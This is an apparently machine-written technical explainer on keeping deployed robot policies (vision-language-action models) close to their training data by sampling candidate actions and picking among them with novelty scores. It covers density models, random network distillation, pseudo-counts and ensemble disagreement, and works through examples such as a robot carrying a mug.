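# Keeping deployed robot policies close to familiar behaviour by selecting actions at run time

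## What a robot policy does at each step, and why its choices are restricted at run time

A robot policy is a learned program that takes in what a robot senses and any instruction, and outputs the robot's next actions. Engineers usually train a policy by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy until its outputs resemble what those people did. The largest recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers make a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text from the web, and training it further to output motor commands.

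After training, the people who run a robot can still restrict what it does without changing its policy. They can sample several possible actions from the policy, compute how closely each resembles the training data, and have the robot execute the most familiar one, a corrected version of it, or none. The rationale is that a robot that repeats what careful people showed it should be about as safe as they were. This can fail when the surroundings, the task or the robot differ from those in the demonstrations, so the main question about these methods is when staying close to the training data guarantees safety.

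### From camera images to movement

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. Its input, called the observation, is two or three camera images, a written command and the angles of the robot's joints. Its output is an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot can carry out before the next query. Each of π0's chunks contains 50 actions. A single action is a handful of numbers. *VeriSpace* (2026) uses seven: six for how the gripper moves and turns, and one for opening or closing it.

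Chunks let a large, slow model send commands to the arm at a high rate, because one pass through the model covers many control steps, as the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. Systems differ in how much of a chunk they use. An early one called ACT computes a new chunk at every time step and blends the overlapping predictions, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Black and colleagues tried blending and dropped it because it made π0 perform worse. Their robots execute the first 16 or 25 actions, depending on the arm, discard the rest and run the policy again on new images.

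That cycle takes 0.8 seconds on the slower arms and 0.5 seconds on the faster ones. During each cycle, the robot moves open loop, meaning new camera images don't affect its motion. Anyone who checks actions before execution therefore approves at least half a second of movement at a time. π0's robots also discard at least half of each chunk, so a score for the whole chunk covers movement that the robot will never make.

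### Why two samples from the same situation can differ

A policy of this kind represents a probability distribution over chunks, and the robot executes one sample from it. In π0 the sampling starts from random noise. A method called flow matching has trained the network to output a velocity, a direction in which to push a noisy chunk so that it comes to resemble a demonstrated one. Write $o$ for the observation, $A^{\tau}$ for the partly cleaned chunk and $\tau$ for progress from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk). Each step is then

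$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network and $\delta = 0.1$, so ten steps complete a chunk. Different starting noise can lead to a different chunk from the same images.

Other VLAs produce actions as tokens, the units in which language models write text. By default, such a model always outputs the most probable action, which may still be a poor one, as *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out. To get varied actions, an engineer divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and samples from them. The samples are almost all alike when the temperature is near zero and become more varied as it rises.

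Extra samples take fairly little additional time. Black and colleagues measured that π0 needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on a consumer graphics card, with 46 spent processing the images and the rest of the observation and 27 on the ten flow steps. A second sample for the same observation can reuse the processed observation. The chunks sampled in one situation are called the candidates, and the frozen policy that generates them is called the base policy.

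The variety comes from demonstrators doing the same job in different ways. According to *ACG* (2025), flow matching and its relative, diffusion, capture this variety. A policy that learned only the average of the demonstrations could output a movement that no demonstrator ever made.

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug across a kitchen counter to a tray. People demonstrated this 100 times on an empty counter, moving the mug low and straight in 90 runs and lifting it in a high arc in 10. All 100 runs succeeded. When the robot is deployed, a drinking glass is standing in the low path. If the policy's output is the same as it was for the empty counter, a single sample has a 90% chance of being the low path, which knocks the glass over. The probability that eight samples include at least one high arc is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. Every sample faithfully imitates a demonstrated motion, but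 most fail because the glass wasn't there in the demonstrations.

In real policies, the gain available from choosing well can be much smaller. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) reports an experiment on world-action models, policies that also predict the camera images their actions will lead to. The experimenters took 64 states from runs of four tasks, sampled 16 candidates in each, and followed every candidate until the task succeeded or time ran out. A candidate picked at random succeeded 50.2% of the time. Picking the best of the 16 in hindsight would have raised that to 59.4%.

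Those two figures imply that all 16 candidates failed in 26 of the 64 states, and that about 85% of candidates succeeded in the other 38. Selection can help only in states where some candidates succeed and others fail, and some of those differences may come from luck later in the run rather than from the first chunk. In the 26 states where every candidate failed, the only useful decision would have been to execute none of them.

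### Familiar states, familiar actions and familiar transitions

Familiar, or in-distribution, means well covered by the training data. The word is ambiguous until one says what is familiar. Let $s$ be the state (the arm, the objects around it and the instruction), $a$ the action and $s'$ the state that results. The probability of meeting all of them together in the training data $D$ splits into three factors:

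$$p_D(s, a, s') = p_D(s)\; p_D(a \mid s)\; p_D(s' \mid s, a).$$

A state is familiar when $p_D(s)$ is high, as it is for the empty counter but not for the counter with a glass on it. An action is familiar in a given state when $p_D(a \mid s)$ is high. On the empty counter, the low path is familiar, the arc is less so, and throwing the mug at the tray is unfamiliar. A transition is the triple of state, action and result, and it can be unfamiliar even when the state and action are both familiar. For example, if the mug is wet and slips, the arm makes a routine lift from a routine position, but the mug stays on the counter.

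Where $p_D(s)$ is close to zero, the data contain almost nothing about which actions people would take, so $p_D(a \mid s)$ cannot be estimated reliably. The policy still outputs a distribution there by extrapolating from the states it was trained on. With the glass on the counter, it may give the low path the same high probability as before, and a check on the action alone would then allow the collision. A check on the state would detect that the state is unfamiliar, but not which of the candidate actions are dangerous. The transition can be checked only after the robot has moved, unless another model predicts its result first.

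Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment conditions. The glass is a shift in the surroundings. An instruction to take the mug to the sink would be a shift in the task, and a replacement gripper with smoother fingers would be a shift in the robot. A robot can also cause a shift itself, when a small mistake leaves its arm in a position that no demonstrator reached. Black and colleagues observe that high-quality demonstrations rarely contain mistakes, so a policy trained only on them does not learn to recover from one. They therefore mix in a larger, lower-quality body of data.

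Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and aleatoric uncertainty from randomness in the world itself, so the two need different remedies. Whether the next demonstrator will carry the mug low or high is aleatoric, because another thousand runs would give a more precise estimate of the 90-to-10 split but leave the next run as unpredictable as before. What the arm should do about the glass is epistemic, because a few dozen demonstrations with a glass present could settle it. Disagreement among samples is an unreliable guide to which kind is present, since the samples disagree on the empty counter even though nothing is wrong, while nine in ten may agree on the path that breaks the glass when it is there.

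### Two sources of the idea

The practice of avoiding unfamiliar actions comes largely from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed log of past behaviour without new trials. The algorithm estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward likely to follow from it. If an action is not in the log, no recorded outcome can correct its estimate. An algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. To counter this, researchers add penalties or limits that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour.

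Control engineers developed a different precaution called run-time assurance, in which a simple, trusted component monitors a complicated controller and takes over when the system nears a limit. It relies on a definition of safety set in advance rather than on training data, so it applies no matter how ordinary an action looks. Offline reinforcement learning keeps actions close to the data because estimates are reliable there, but this does not ensure safety because the data can include bad actions.

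In the literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who heads the company STATE16, writes that a high probability under the policy does not imply permission to act. The review gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a reaction delay of a quarter of a second, moderate brakes and a 20-centimetre margin, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view so that only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the motion should not go ahead, even if it has the highest probability under the policy in that aisle.

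### Why restrict the choices instead of retraining

Often the people who run the robot cannot retrain the policy. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 VLA in July 2026 only to early-access partners. A customer of such a model may have access to little more than its outputs. Cost is another obstacle to retraining. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that flow-based VLAs can be expensive to train, and their size is growing. π0 has 3.3 billion parameters, while *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion, though training updates only its action head, the part that turns the model's internal features into motion.

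Retraining does not always take much time or data. Parada reports that a smaller model in the Gemini family adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. But any retraining produces a new policy, which someone has to test again. Rules also differ from site to site, and the examples given by Or include restricted zones, payload limits and fleet policies. An operator can change a run-time rule of this kind in an afternoon without collecting any demonstrations. Unlike selection, though, retraining can add behaviour. If the base policy never produces the high arc, no method of choosing among its samples will find one.

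In a proof of concept in November 2026, humanoid robots running DeepMind's newer Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets at two Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The company Figure reports that its robots completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes where they had never trained. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, judges that rate too low for dependable chores.

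### The order of decisions

A complete run-time system makes its decisions in roughly this order, and its builders then have to test the result.

1. Score the candidates. A novelty score is a number that rises as a state, action or transition becomes less like the training data.
2. Choose one. Best-of-N means sampling N candidates and executing the one with the highest score. That score may measure familiarity, or it may come from a verifier, a separate model that scores candidates by how likely they are to succeed or to be safe. With the glass on the counter, familiarity favours the low path and a good verifier the arc.
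3. Reject them all if even the best one falls short of a set threshold.
4. Fall back on something else when that happens, such as braking, retreating or asking a person.
5. Shield the robot with explicit rules. A shield, or safety filter, overrides or corrects an action that would take the robot outside a stated safe set, for instance by keeping the mug five centimetres from any other object.
6. Test the whole system, including how often it stops runs that would have gone well and how often it lets failing ones continue.

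Much of the testing takes place in simulation. LIBERO has 130 tasks in which an arm follows written instructions, with groups of tasks that vary the layout, the objects or the goal. RoboCasa simulates household work in many different kitchens, from opening a drawer to jobs with several stages. SimplerEnv recreates a few real robot setups, so researchers can evaluate policies trained on real-world data without needing the hardware. The standard scores in all three measure task completion, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the tray can often still be counted as successful.

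## Measuring how familiar an action is

A novelty score can depend on the observation alone or on both the observation and a proposed action. All candidate actions in a given situation share the same observation, so only a score that depends on the action can rank them.

Researchers usually judge a score by how well it separates failed runs from successful ones. They commonly measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score can track unfamiliarity closely and still have a low AUROC, because unfamiliar situations don't always lead to failure.

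### Density models and distances between features

The most direct approach is to estimate the probability density of the training observations and treat low density as novelty. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tried this with a flow, a network that converts observations into Gaussian noise through many small steps. Computing the density of the observation itself requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the way, which is hard to estimate when an observation has many dimensions. Their preferred score, logpZO, uses only the end point $Z(O)$ of the conversion:

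$$u(O) = \lVert Z(O) \rVert^2.$$

Under logpZO, a familiar observation maps to ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one tends to map to a point far from zero. Computing the score takes about 0.04 seconds per step on a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.45 seconds for a rival method that samples 256 action chunks at every step. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores and found that logpZO gave the most consistent results. They also noticed that their learned scores sometimes depended mostly on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and little on the images.

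A cheaper option is to reuse the policy's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes on the way from images to actions. If the training data's features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector $z$ is

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

The covariance scales distance by the data's spread in each direction. A deviation of 2 counts as 2 along a direction with standard deviation 1, but as 0.5 along a direction with standard deviation 4. *Rewind-IL* (2026) uses this distance, with a single Gaussian, as one of its baseline failure detectors. A single Gaussian fits poorly when the data form separate clusters, for instance one per task, because the empty space between clusters can lie close to the overall mean. A Gaussian mixture has several centres, so the score is the distance to the nearest one.

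In *Act, Think or Abstain*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) took features from two VLAs, π0 and the smaller SmolVLA, at the first time step, before the robot moved. They compressed the features to 64 dimensions and fitted mixtures of three Gaussians to them. A small classifier then turned the score from these mixtures into one of three decisions: act, reason further, or refuse. They report macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each decision and averages the results.

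| Input to the classifier | SmolVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| One mixture on joined visual and text features | 85.8% | 87.5% |
| Mixture on visual features | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance on visual features | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| All of these scores plus a text mixture | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Mixture on text features | 54.8% | 55.0% |

Nearly all the useful information is visual, and adding the instruction improves the result by about 1.5 percentage points. Text alone does badly because the instructions are repetitive and carry little information about the scene. The classifier does worse with every score at once than with a single good one.

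The F1 figures are weaker evidence about partly unfamiliar tasks, which were meant to trigger further reasoning. Real examples were scarce, so Izzo and colleagues made training examples for that class by blending features of successful and failed runs. Their trial on a physical arm is more informative. The system refused 40 of 90 runs, and by their count 34 of those would have failed. The check adds about half a second before the first action. It runs only once per episode, so it would miss a glass that someone puts down after the episode starts.

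The classifier also learned from runs labelled as successes or failures, an advantage that a pure novelty score lacks. *SAFE* (2025), which trains a failure detector on a VLA's internal features, uses such labels too. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and tasks, Izzo and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes let through. Their system reached 93.6%, SAFE 89.5%, and logpZO, the only one trained without failures, 75.4%.

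### Pixels, features and separate inputs

Distances between raw images mostly reflect lighting and camera position. The policy's internal features drop much of that variation, but they can also drop something important. If they are the same with and without the glass on the counter, no score computed from them can show whether the glass is there.

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, examined which features register which changes. They attached small scoring functions, or heads, to a frozen SmolVLA. Each head computes

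$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $Z$ holds the features of the training observations, $k$ is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 with distance, $K$ contains the similarities among the training observations, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The score is close to 0 beside an isolated training observation and close to 1 far from all of them. Fitting a head takes one pass over the data and one matrix factorisation.

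Some heads each covered a single input (one camera, the instruction, or the robot's joint and gripper readings) before the policy mixed the inputs. When the experimenters reworded the instruction, the instruction head separated altered from unaltered starts with an AUROC of 1.00, while the other single-input heads stayed at 0.50. When they shifted the gripper's reported position 3 centimetres from its true position, the head on the robot's readings also reached 1.00. A head that summarised the whole observation stayed at 0.50 because the robot's eight readings had little weight among almost 2,900 numbers.

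The opposite happened when the robot received an instruction from another task that named objects missing from the scene. The scene and the instruction were each familiar, so every single-input head stayed at chance, while the whole-observation head reached 0.93. An operator who wants to catch both kinds of change therefore needs single-input heads and a whole-observation head.

### Random network distillation

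Random network distillation (RND) uses two small networks. An engineer gives the first one, $g$, random weights and freezes it. The second one, $f$, learns to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on the training data. The score is the remaining error:

$$u(s,a) = \lVert f(s,a) - g(s,a) \rVert^2.$$

The outputs of $g$ have no meaning on their own. The error is small on the data used to train $f$ and usually larger elsewhere. Scoring a candidate takes one pass through each network.

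Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) found in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that the method is sensitive to its design. An earlier study had concluded that RND could not tell logged actions from random ones. In that study's code, $f$ had two fewer layers than $g$, which may have left $f$ unable to match $g$ even on familiar data. If $f$ is larger than $g$, it sometimes matches $g$ on unfamiliar inputs too, which makes them look familiar.

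How the action enters the networks also matters. When Nikulin and colleagues joined the state and action into one list, RND detected unfamiliar actions, but a policy trained to reduce the score failed to reach the logged actions. They solved this by using the state to rescale and shift the action's features inside $g$. Joining the two may therefore be enough for choosing among fixed candidates, but not for correcting an action by following the slope of the score.

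Many robot systems, including the one in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), apply RND only to the observation, so they cannot use it to rank candidate actions. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) computed RND from the features behind the predicted actions of π0.5, a successor of π0. Over 12 kinds of shift in LIBERO-PRO, with 500 runs each, its AUROC for detecting failures ranged from 0.54 to 0.97 and averaged 0.74. On a physical arm trained with a green cup and tested with a black one, RND reached 0.95, the best of five methods. Lee and Har point out that successful runs can also stray from the reference features. The result on the arm may be higher than the LIBERO-PRO average because novelty and failure coincide more often in a single narrow task.

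### Counting with coin flips

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) introduces a score that estimates how many times the data contain a given input. The score can be read as a count, whereas an RND error has no natural unit.

Go through the training data and attach a fresh random sign to each record, +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose an input $x$ occurs $n$ times and receives the signs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, with mean $z_n$. Each $c_i^2$ equals 1, and the product of two independent signs averages zero, so

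$$\mathbb{E}[z_n^2] = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathbb{E}[c_i^2] + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]\Big) = \frac{n + 0}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

For $n = 4$ there are 16 equally likely sequences of signs. The mean is +1 or −1 in 2 of them, +½ or −½ in 8, and 0 in the other 6. The expected square of the mean is therefore $\tfrac{2}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{8}{16}\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac14$. For $n = 100$ it is $\tfrac{1}{100}$, so the mean is typically about 0.1 away from zero.

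Now train a network to predict the sign from the input, with squared error as the loss. The signs are random, so the best the network can do is output the mean of the signs it saw for each input, which is $z_n$. Squaring the output gives an estimate of $1/n$. A single sign makes this estimate very noisy, so each record gets $d$ signs and the network has $d$ outputs:

$$\frac{1}{\hat n(x)} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x)^2.$$

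With 20 signs, an input that occurs 4 times scores about 0.25, give or take 0.07, and one that occurs 100 times scores about 0.010, give or take 0.003. Two camera images are almost never identical, but the network gives similar inputs similar outputs, so the result is a pseudo-count, a rough count of similar records in the data. In a simulated grid where Lobel and colleagues knew the true counts, their network estimated them accurately, while RND's errors were much more scattered.

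In its plain form, the score can make a dangerous action look familiar. For inputs very different from the training data, the network's output tends towards 0, which corresponds to a very large count, so throwing the mug at the tray could look like the most familiar action. Lobel and colleagues prevent this by adding the output of a frozen random network, scaled so that its mean square is 1, to the trained network's output. Where the trained network outputs 0, the estimated count is then about 1.

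The original score counts states. Counting a state together with an action makes it possible to rank candidate actions, and a method called TACO uses pseudo-counts to select among a VLA's samples. On the empty counter, the low path would have a count near 90 and the high arc a count near 10. The count measures how often demonstrators did something, not how well it went, so a mistake they made 50 times outranks a good movement they showed 5 times.

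### The policy's own confidence

A VLA that outputs tokens assigns a probability to each one. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen tokens over the $D$ dimensions of an action:

$$c = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_k\, p_k^{(d)}.$$

Computing the confidence $c$ needs no training and almost no extra computation. Zollo and Zemel tested whether $c$ is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of runs with a confidence of 80% succeed. For the VLA OpenVLA on LIBERO, calibration improved until about the middle of a run and then levelled off or worsened. One reason is that a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even after the task has become impossible, for instance once a bottle has fallen over. They also reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidences, which reduced the gap between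 confidence and success rate by up to about 40% for OpenVLA.

π0 and other flow-based policies do not output token probabilities for their actions. Their users can instead estimate the policy's density from samples, by scoring each of the $N$ candidates by its similarity to all of them:

$$\hat p(a_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(a_i, a_j).$$

Scoring each candidate by the share of candidates close to it is kernel density estimation. If seven of eight candidates follow the low path and one follows the high arc, each low candidate scores about 7/8 and the arc about 1/8. The only extra computation is the sampling, which for π0 takes at most 46 + 8 × 27 = 262 milliseconds for eight candidates. But if the policy ignores the glass, the low path still scores 7/8.

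Other methods summarise the candidates in a single number. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) averages their standard deviation over the steps that the robot will execute. Standard deviation can mislead when demonstrators used several methods, because two well-practised paths that lie far apart produce a large value. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* therefore uses entropy, which depends on how evenly the candidates divide among the paths, not on how far apart the paths are.

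Some recent methods need only one sample. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) measures how much the path from noise to the finished chunk bends, which takes almost no extra computation. The path can bend because several actions are valid or because the network is extrapolating, and the bend alone doesn't show which. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) uses a related local measure of how ambiguous the particular chunk being generated is, whereas the spread of samples measures how varied all possible chunks are. Training the policy to predict its own variance also fails to separate noise from lack of knowledge, a limitation that *LM-X* (2026) acknowledges in its own method.

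Even so, these scores can predict failure well. In Lee and Har's tests, sample spread had an average AUROC of 0.81 and sample entropy 0.84, both higher than RND. Keller and colleagues offer an explanation. Before their policy had seen any demonstrations of seven test tasks, its samples spread more widely on those tasks, so entropy happened to follow the amount of data (rank correlation 0.64). Once every task had some demonstrations, the correlation dropped to 0.21. Sample spread may therefore help detect entirely new tasks but be less reliable within tasks that the data partly cover.

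### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where the data determine the answer, the members should agree, and where they don't, the members may differ. Lee and Har write the variance of the predicted action $a$ in situation $x$ as two parts, with $\theta$ standing for the weights of one member:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x, \theta)]}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

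The same split applies to predicted outcomes. Suppose two predictors each give a Gaussian forecast of how far from the edge of the tray a mug will land. For a mug with a slippery handle that the data cover well, both predict 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 5. For a mug of an unknown shape, one predicts 6 centimetres and the other 14, each with a standard deviation of 3. The total variance is the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means, which is 25 + 0 = 25 for the slippery mug and 9 + 16 = 25 for the unknown one. An alarm based on total variance would therefore treat the two mugs the same, although more data would help only with the unknown one.

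Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, isolate ignorance with the Jensen-Rényi divergence. It is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members:

$$D = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H_2(p_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\log \int p(y)^2\,dy.$$

For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, this works out to

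$$D = \log 2 - \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\big).$$

The divergence $D$ is 0 for the slippery mug and 0.54 for the unknown mug, not far below the maximum of 0.69 for two such predictors. The ignorance term of the variance would also separate the two cases, at 0 against 16, but $D$ also weighs the disagreement against the noise. If each predictor had a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, a gap of 8 centimetres would be small relative to the noise, and $D$ would fall to 0.009.

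The members can agree and still be wrong, because they share the same data and usually the same architecture. Keller and colleagues note that in practice they often converge to similar functions. Five policies trained on the 100 runs with an empty counter have all learned to take the low path, and nothing in those runs trained them to respond to a glass, so all five can agree on an action that sends the mug into one.

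Ensembles of whole policies also need a lot of compute and memory. Keller and colleagues trained a second SmolVLA for about 4 GPU-hours to get an ensemble of two, then needed 38.8 GPU-minutes to score 500 starting situations. One of their heads needed 0.8 GPU-minutes for the same task. Five copies of π0 would hold 16.5 billion parameters, and running them one after another at 73 milliseconds each would take 365 milliseconds, most of the robot's half-second cycle. Five small heads of a million parameters each would add only 0.15% to the size of one π0. Seo and colleagues use an ensemble of this smaller kind. Its networks predict the next features from the current features and an action, so it scores transitions. However, the heads share one set of features, so none of them can use information that those features omit.

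Lee and Har create versions of a single policy by making small random changes to some of its weights, then measure how much the output changes when the sampling noise is fixed. The average AUROC was 0.87 with five versions and 0.85 with two, compared with 0.81 for ordinary sampling. The method needs no extra training, but each version needs its own pass through the model. Its lowest AUROC was 0.64, in a group of tasks where objects had moved, and ordinary sampling scored 0.48 there. In a failure from another group with moved objects, the policy picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate used to be.

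### Unfamiliarity, harm and the choice among candidates

Many unfamiliar changes are harmless. Keller and colleagues found that mild image noise raised the score of their wrist-camera head without reducing success. Of the changes their best head detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points and others caused complete failure. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a vision-language model to examine each anomaly and dismiss those that don't threaten the task.

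Run-time selection depends on comparing candidate actions, and the evidence is thinnest for this comparison. Across tasks, Keller and colleagues' best score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with failure, but counting the demonstrations of each task did slightly better, at 0.82. Within a task, no score predicted failure with an AUROC above 0.61, partly because the same start often led to different outcomes. The AUROC rose to 0.79 when the experimenters deliberately altered images and instructions. They did not test choosing among candidate actions, which is harder still because the candidates share the exact situation as well as the task.

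| Score | Failure it can detect | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Density model of observations | The robot faces a scene unlike any in the data | A bad candidate in a familiar scene |
| Gaussian mixture on internal features | The scene is new or, with joined features, doesn't fit the instruction | A small object that the features omit |
| RND on state and action | The action is one that nobody demonstrated in this state | An unfamiliar action on which the two networks happen to agree |
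| Coin-flip pseudo-count | The action is rare in the data | A mistake that demonstrators often made |
| Token confidence | The policy's probabilities are split between several actions | A confident mistake, or a task that has already become impossible |
| Kernel density over candidates | One sample strays from the rest | A mistake that most samples share |
| Ensemble disagreement | The data leave the right action or its result undetermined | An error that all members learned from the same data |

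## Executing the most familiar of several sampled actions

Once every candidate has a familiarity score, the simplest rule is to execute the candidate with the highest one. The robot's computer repeats four steps each time it queries the policy:

1. Process the camera images and the instruction once, and store the intermediate results.
2. Sample N action chunks.
3. Compute a familiarity score for each chunk.
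4. Execute the first part of the highest-scoring chunk, discard the rest, and start again with new images.

With $o$ for the observation and instruction, $a_i$ for the candidates and $f$ for the score, the robot executes

$$a^\star = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} f(o, a_i).$$

The frozen policy could have sampled $a^\star$ anyway, so selection changes only how often the robot makes each movement, but this can still greatly affect success. In *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran fine-tuned policies in the same test scenes with different fixed starting noises. Success rates varied between 0% and 80% depending on the noise alone.

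Storing the results of the first step cut π0's computing time by 73.2% when Yang and colleagues used 32 candidates.

### Density among the candidates and density in the data

A candidate can be typical of the policy's other samples or typical of the demonstrations. Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, compare the candidates with one another. They sample 100 chunks from a diffusion policy and look at the eighth action of each, which is the last one the robot executes before the next query. They then apply kernel density estimation to these actions, with the kernel

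$$k(a_i, a_j) \propto \exp\!\left[-\tfrac12\left(\frac{\lVert t_i - t_j\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{pos}}^2} + \frac{\theta_{ij}^2}{\sigma_{\text{rot}}^2} + \frac{(g_i-g_j)^2}{\sigma_{\text{grip}}^2}\right)\right],$$

where $t$ is the gripper's position, $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between two gripper orientations and $g$ the gripper's opening. The robot executes the chunk whose eighth action has the highest density. A version that compared whole chunks did no better than a random choice, probably because 100 samples are too few to estimate a density in so many dimensions.

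On ten simulated datasets with 100 test episodes each, KDPE raised the average success rate from 84.9% to 88.2% with one network architecture and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Chance could produce a difference of 2 or 3 points, so only the first gain is clear. In a control experiment, Rosasco and colleagues executed the *least* dense candidate, which had a larger effect, lowering success to 71.6% and 71.3%. Density therefore seems better at identifying bad outliers than at identifying the best candidate. On a physical arm, KDPE succeeded in 144 of 210 episodes over four tasks and the unaided policy in 136, a difference well within chance.

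TACO, the method of Yang and colleagues, compares the candidates with the demonstrations, using a coin-flip pseudo-count. Yang and colleagues borrow the penalty for unfamiliar actions from offline reinforcement learning. They look for the action with the highest chance of success minus $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of similar records in the data. They then assume that success is proportional to the density of demonstrations:

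$$P(\text{success} \mid o, a) \propto p_D(o, a).$$

A higher count then raises the first term and lowers the penalty, so the best candidate is the one with the highest count. This argument depends on the assumption, which is already false for the mug on the empty counter, where the low path is nine times as common as the high arc although both always succeeded. The error is harmless on the empty counter, but it matters when a glass stands in the low path.

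The counting network takes the policy's own features as input. These are hard to obtain for demonstrated actions, because a flow-based policy has only processed noisy actions in training. Yang and colleagues therefore add noise to each demonstrated action 50 times, run the policy on every noisy version, and keep the features from the run whose predicted action comes closest to the original. On three tasks, π0 alone succeeded 29.0% of the time and TACO 43.0%. TACO's success rate fell to 34.7% when the counting network had to learn its own features from images and actions, and to 39.0% when random network distillation replaced the coin flips.

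Yang and colleagues report gains on four simulated benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Base policy | Alone | With TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 1.0 (two arms, 9 tasks) | π0 | 32.2% | 41.3% |
| SimplerEnv (4 tasks) | π0 | 48.0% | 55.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms, 41 tasks) | π0.5 | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| LIBERO-Long (10 multi-stage tasks) | π0.5 | 94.8% | 96.6% |

The strongest evidence comes from RoboTwin 2.0, where success rose by 4.7 points with 50 candidates. Each success rate was measured over 4,100 episodes, 100 scenes for each of 41 tasks, so the gain is more than twice what chance would plausibly produce. Success rose in 34 tasks and fell in four. The gain on LIBERO-Long comes entirely from one task, placing two moka pots on a stove, where success rose from 68% to 86%. Gains and losses on the other nine tasks cancel out.

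With 30 candidates per query, TACO also raised the success rate on a physical two-armed robot by an average of 16 percentage points over five tasks. Yang and colleagues do not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error. The largest gain, 25 points, came in a task that includes picking up a pen. People had demonstrated several ways of grasping it, and π0 alone often switched back and forth between them. In these tests the objects lay within an area of about 3 by 4 centimetres, so the scenes stayed close to the demonstrations.

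### Ten candidates and a wrong majority

Suppose people have demonstrated picking up an empty mug 100 times, 60 times by the rim, 30 times by the handle and 10 times around the body. The robot now has to pick up a mug full of coffee. Full mugs are new to its policy, which still samples grasps in the same proportions as the demonstrations. A grip on the rim usually tips the mug, so the three grasps now have very different chances of success.

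| Grasp | Candidates out of 10 | Density among candidates | Count in the data | Chance of no spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim | 6 | 0.6 | 60 | 20% |
| Handle | 3 | 0.3 | 30 | 90% |
| Body | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 60% |

A candidate picked at random avoids a spill with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 45\%$. Choosing by density or by count selects the rim, which reduces the probability to 20%, whereas choosing the handle would have raised it to 90%.

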